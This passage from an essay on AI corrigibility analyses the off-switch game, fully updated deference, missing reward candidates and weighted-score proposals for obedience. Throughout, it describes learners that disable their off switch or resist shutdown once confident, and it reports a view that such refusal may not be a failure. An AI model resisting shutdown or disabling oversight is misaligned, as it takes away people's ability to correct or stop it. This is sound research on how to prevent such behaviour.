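A robot with no errors in its code may also stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the off switch the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot could disable the switch, learn from them, and decide for itself. In the table, a robot that is 80% sure expects 1.38 from waiting for a person with β = 1. If it could disable the switch, watch her for a day, and learn for certain whether she likes the plan, it would expect 1.60.

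The general form of this difficulty is called the problem of fully updated deference. Once a learner has taken in all the evidence it expects to get, it learns nothing new from an order to stop, so it no longer has a reason to defer, whether or not it has the right reward function. If it is still unsure between reward functions that no evidence can distinguish, it maximises their average, just as it would maximise a fixed reward function. A learner that foresees this may resist shutdown even earlier, because shutdown would stop it from finishing its learning and using what it learned.

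Some supporters of reward uncertainty reply that this problem is not a strong argument against their approach. In the usual illustration, the learner gives the person's true reward function a prior probability of zero. If the true function is among the candidates and the learner has the right model of the person, it works out what she wants from the evidence. It then refuses to shut down only when, as far as anyone could tell from the evidence, stopping would be worse for her. That refusal is arguably not a failure, and the real problem is misspecification. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a similar diagnosis and adds that human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows exactly what kind of mistakes people make.

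Critics can accept all of this and still object that the learning procedure now has to give the right answer in the limit of infinite data. They wanted a corrigible system as protection in case the procedure got it wrong. The theorems on learners whose candidates omit the true reward function, and on reward functions that fit the data equally well, are reasons to doubt that it will get it right. A prior over every computable reward function would include the true one if that is computable, but nobody could calculate with such a prior, and the data still could not distinguish between reward functions that fit equally well.

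The critics' answer is convincing for a learner that has learned everything it can. It is less convincing as an objection to using reward uncertainty temporarily, while the learner still has much to find out and researchers improve their models of people. But the robot in the off-switch example stops deferring at odds of 12 to 1, long before it has learned everything it could. How long the protection lasts depends on the stakes and on how often the person makes mistakes.

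### A tied learner and a confident one

Failing to find the true reward function can make a learner either more or less willing to defer. In the cup example, the learner's belief in candidate A stayed at 50% while the laptop was on a shelf. Suppose someone moves the laptop back to the table, so that the low path is worth 1 under A and −1 under B, compared with stopping. Taking the path at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting for a person with β = 1 to decide is worth 0.23, so the learner waits. The person can then stop it for any reason, including one it can't represent, such as the cup passing too close to her face.

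In the example with the missing feature, the learner becomes almost certain of A, although the person cares only about her distance from the cup. The learner expects a reward of 1 from taking the low path and 0.73 from waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

Uncertainty between equally supported reward functions keeps a learner open to correction only if the person's decision to stop the robot could help show which one is true. If the candidates differ only in ways that never affect what she does, her order gives no information about which is true, and the learner gains nothing by waiting. The learner must also keep its full posterior, because one that stores only a point estimate assigns no value to asking.

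### Noticing that a candidate is missing

A confident learner may still receive corrections that none of its candidates can explain. Under A with β = 1, the person is expected to stop the robot on the low path 26.9% of the time, so the chance of her doing so 16 times in a row is less than one in a billion. A sensible reasoner would conclude that its list of candidates was missing something. A reader commenting on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* uses this kind of argument to reject the claim that Bayesian learners eventually stop being correctable. The reader says that people would change their minds if the sun stopped rising in the east.

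The reader also appeals to the martingale property of Bayesian beliefs, which says that a learner can't expect its own belief to rise or fall on average. This doesn't imply, as the reader concludes, that the next change has a 50% chance of being a fall. If the cup learner assigns 99% to A and 1% to B, the next answer has a 73% chance of raising its belief in A slightly and a 27% chance of lowering it by more. The property also holds only under the learner's own probabilities. If the true reward function is missing from the learner's candidates, an outsider who knows it may be able to predict that the learner will grow more and more certain of a wrong candidate.

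Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the list, so a learner needs a predictive check to conclude that a candidate is missing. A useful check compares the 16 stops the learner observed with the roughly 4 expected under A. A low probability for the observed series is not enough, because even a typical series of 16 answers has a probability of only about 1 in 11,000 under A.

The learner also has to assign some probability to the possibility that none of its candidate reward functions is right, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule is awkward to apply to this hypothesis because it doesn't predict any particular answer. The learner then needs a source of new candidates and records detailed enough to test them.

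The learner also has to obey while it searches. None of its existing candidate reward functions gives it a reason to, so the designer has to add a rule that makes it obey. Milli and colleagues added such a rule, which kept their robot obeying after it failed to predict the early orders.

Even a learner with all of this may never encounter a choice it failed to predict. When the weight of the arm kept the person from lifting the cup, A predicted her choices perfectly. A learner that estimates β can also attribute her unexpected corrections to carelessness. In the example with the missing feature, this lowers β from 1 to 0.37 and the value of waiting from 0.73 to 0.59, so the learner has even less reason to defer.

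The post replies that such a learner behaves corrigibly for a while but stops doing so after some number of updates. It calls instead for a system that keeps understanding that it may be flawed, whatever else it learns. The author thinks this would be easy to build into a toy model but very hard to build into a realistic general-purpose reasoner.

In the off-switch example, a permanent doubt of 10% about every plan would make the robot wait. But the robot would also keep asking about plans the person has always liked, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is ineffective. The author's objection holds for a learner that has only Bayes' rule and a fixed list of candidates. Whether it holds for a learner that can add candidates depends on the designer's test and on the rule for what to do when the test fails, neither of which comes from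 reward uncertainty.

### Obedience that does not depend on uncertainty

Some recent work still relies on uncertainty. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two robots and calculate which beliefs lead both to accept supervision. In some cases, a robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational, which a designer would be unlikely to predict.

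Other researchers try to make obedience part of the goal. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives a system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and tries to convert other goals into corrigible ones. He points out that this matters during training too, because a system with a partly learned goal may have a reason to resist learning the rest. Max Harms informally proposes a system whose ultimate goal is to empower the people in charge without manipulating them. According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, such a system would have a strong incentive to let those people make certain mistakes, and only its aversion to manipulation would counter that incentive.

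Nayebi gives the most detailed formal proposal of these. He starts from five requirements that Soares and colleagues published in 2015: a system should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five in every environment of a certain kind. However, these environments include catastrophes that earn positive reward, so the theorem applies to systems whose reward function is already wrong.

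His alternative gives the robot five separate scores, for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The robot maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh deference. Suppose the weights are 40, 25, 20, 10 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting gains 80 weighted points over acting. The scores for truth, irreversible effects and the task can together favour acting by at most 52 points. The robot therefore waits even if it is certain that the plan is good and that the person will wrongly stop it.

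This would work for a learner that is confident in the wrong reward function, a case that reward uncertainty can't protect against. But the robot in the one-round version waits whenever it can, so a household robot built this way might ask about every mug. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an obedient robot can do harm on average, and he guarantees a benefit only if the person switches the robot off whenever she should expect its plan to be worse than stopping.

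In practice, a robot would probably have to learn the scores from data, and Nayebi bounds the resulting risk in the one-round game. Suppose that every irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least 0.5 and that the robot plans perfectly. With the weights above, the probability that it acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is then at most about 1.6 times the largest error in its learned total over all possible histories of the game. An error of 0.1 gives a limit of about 16%. With an error of 0.7, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Nayebi says the remaining problem is data coverage and generalisation.
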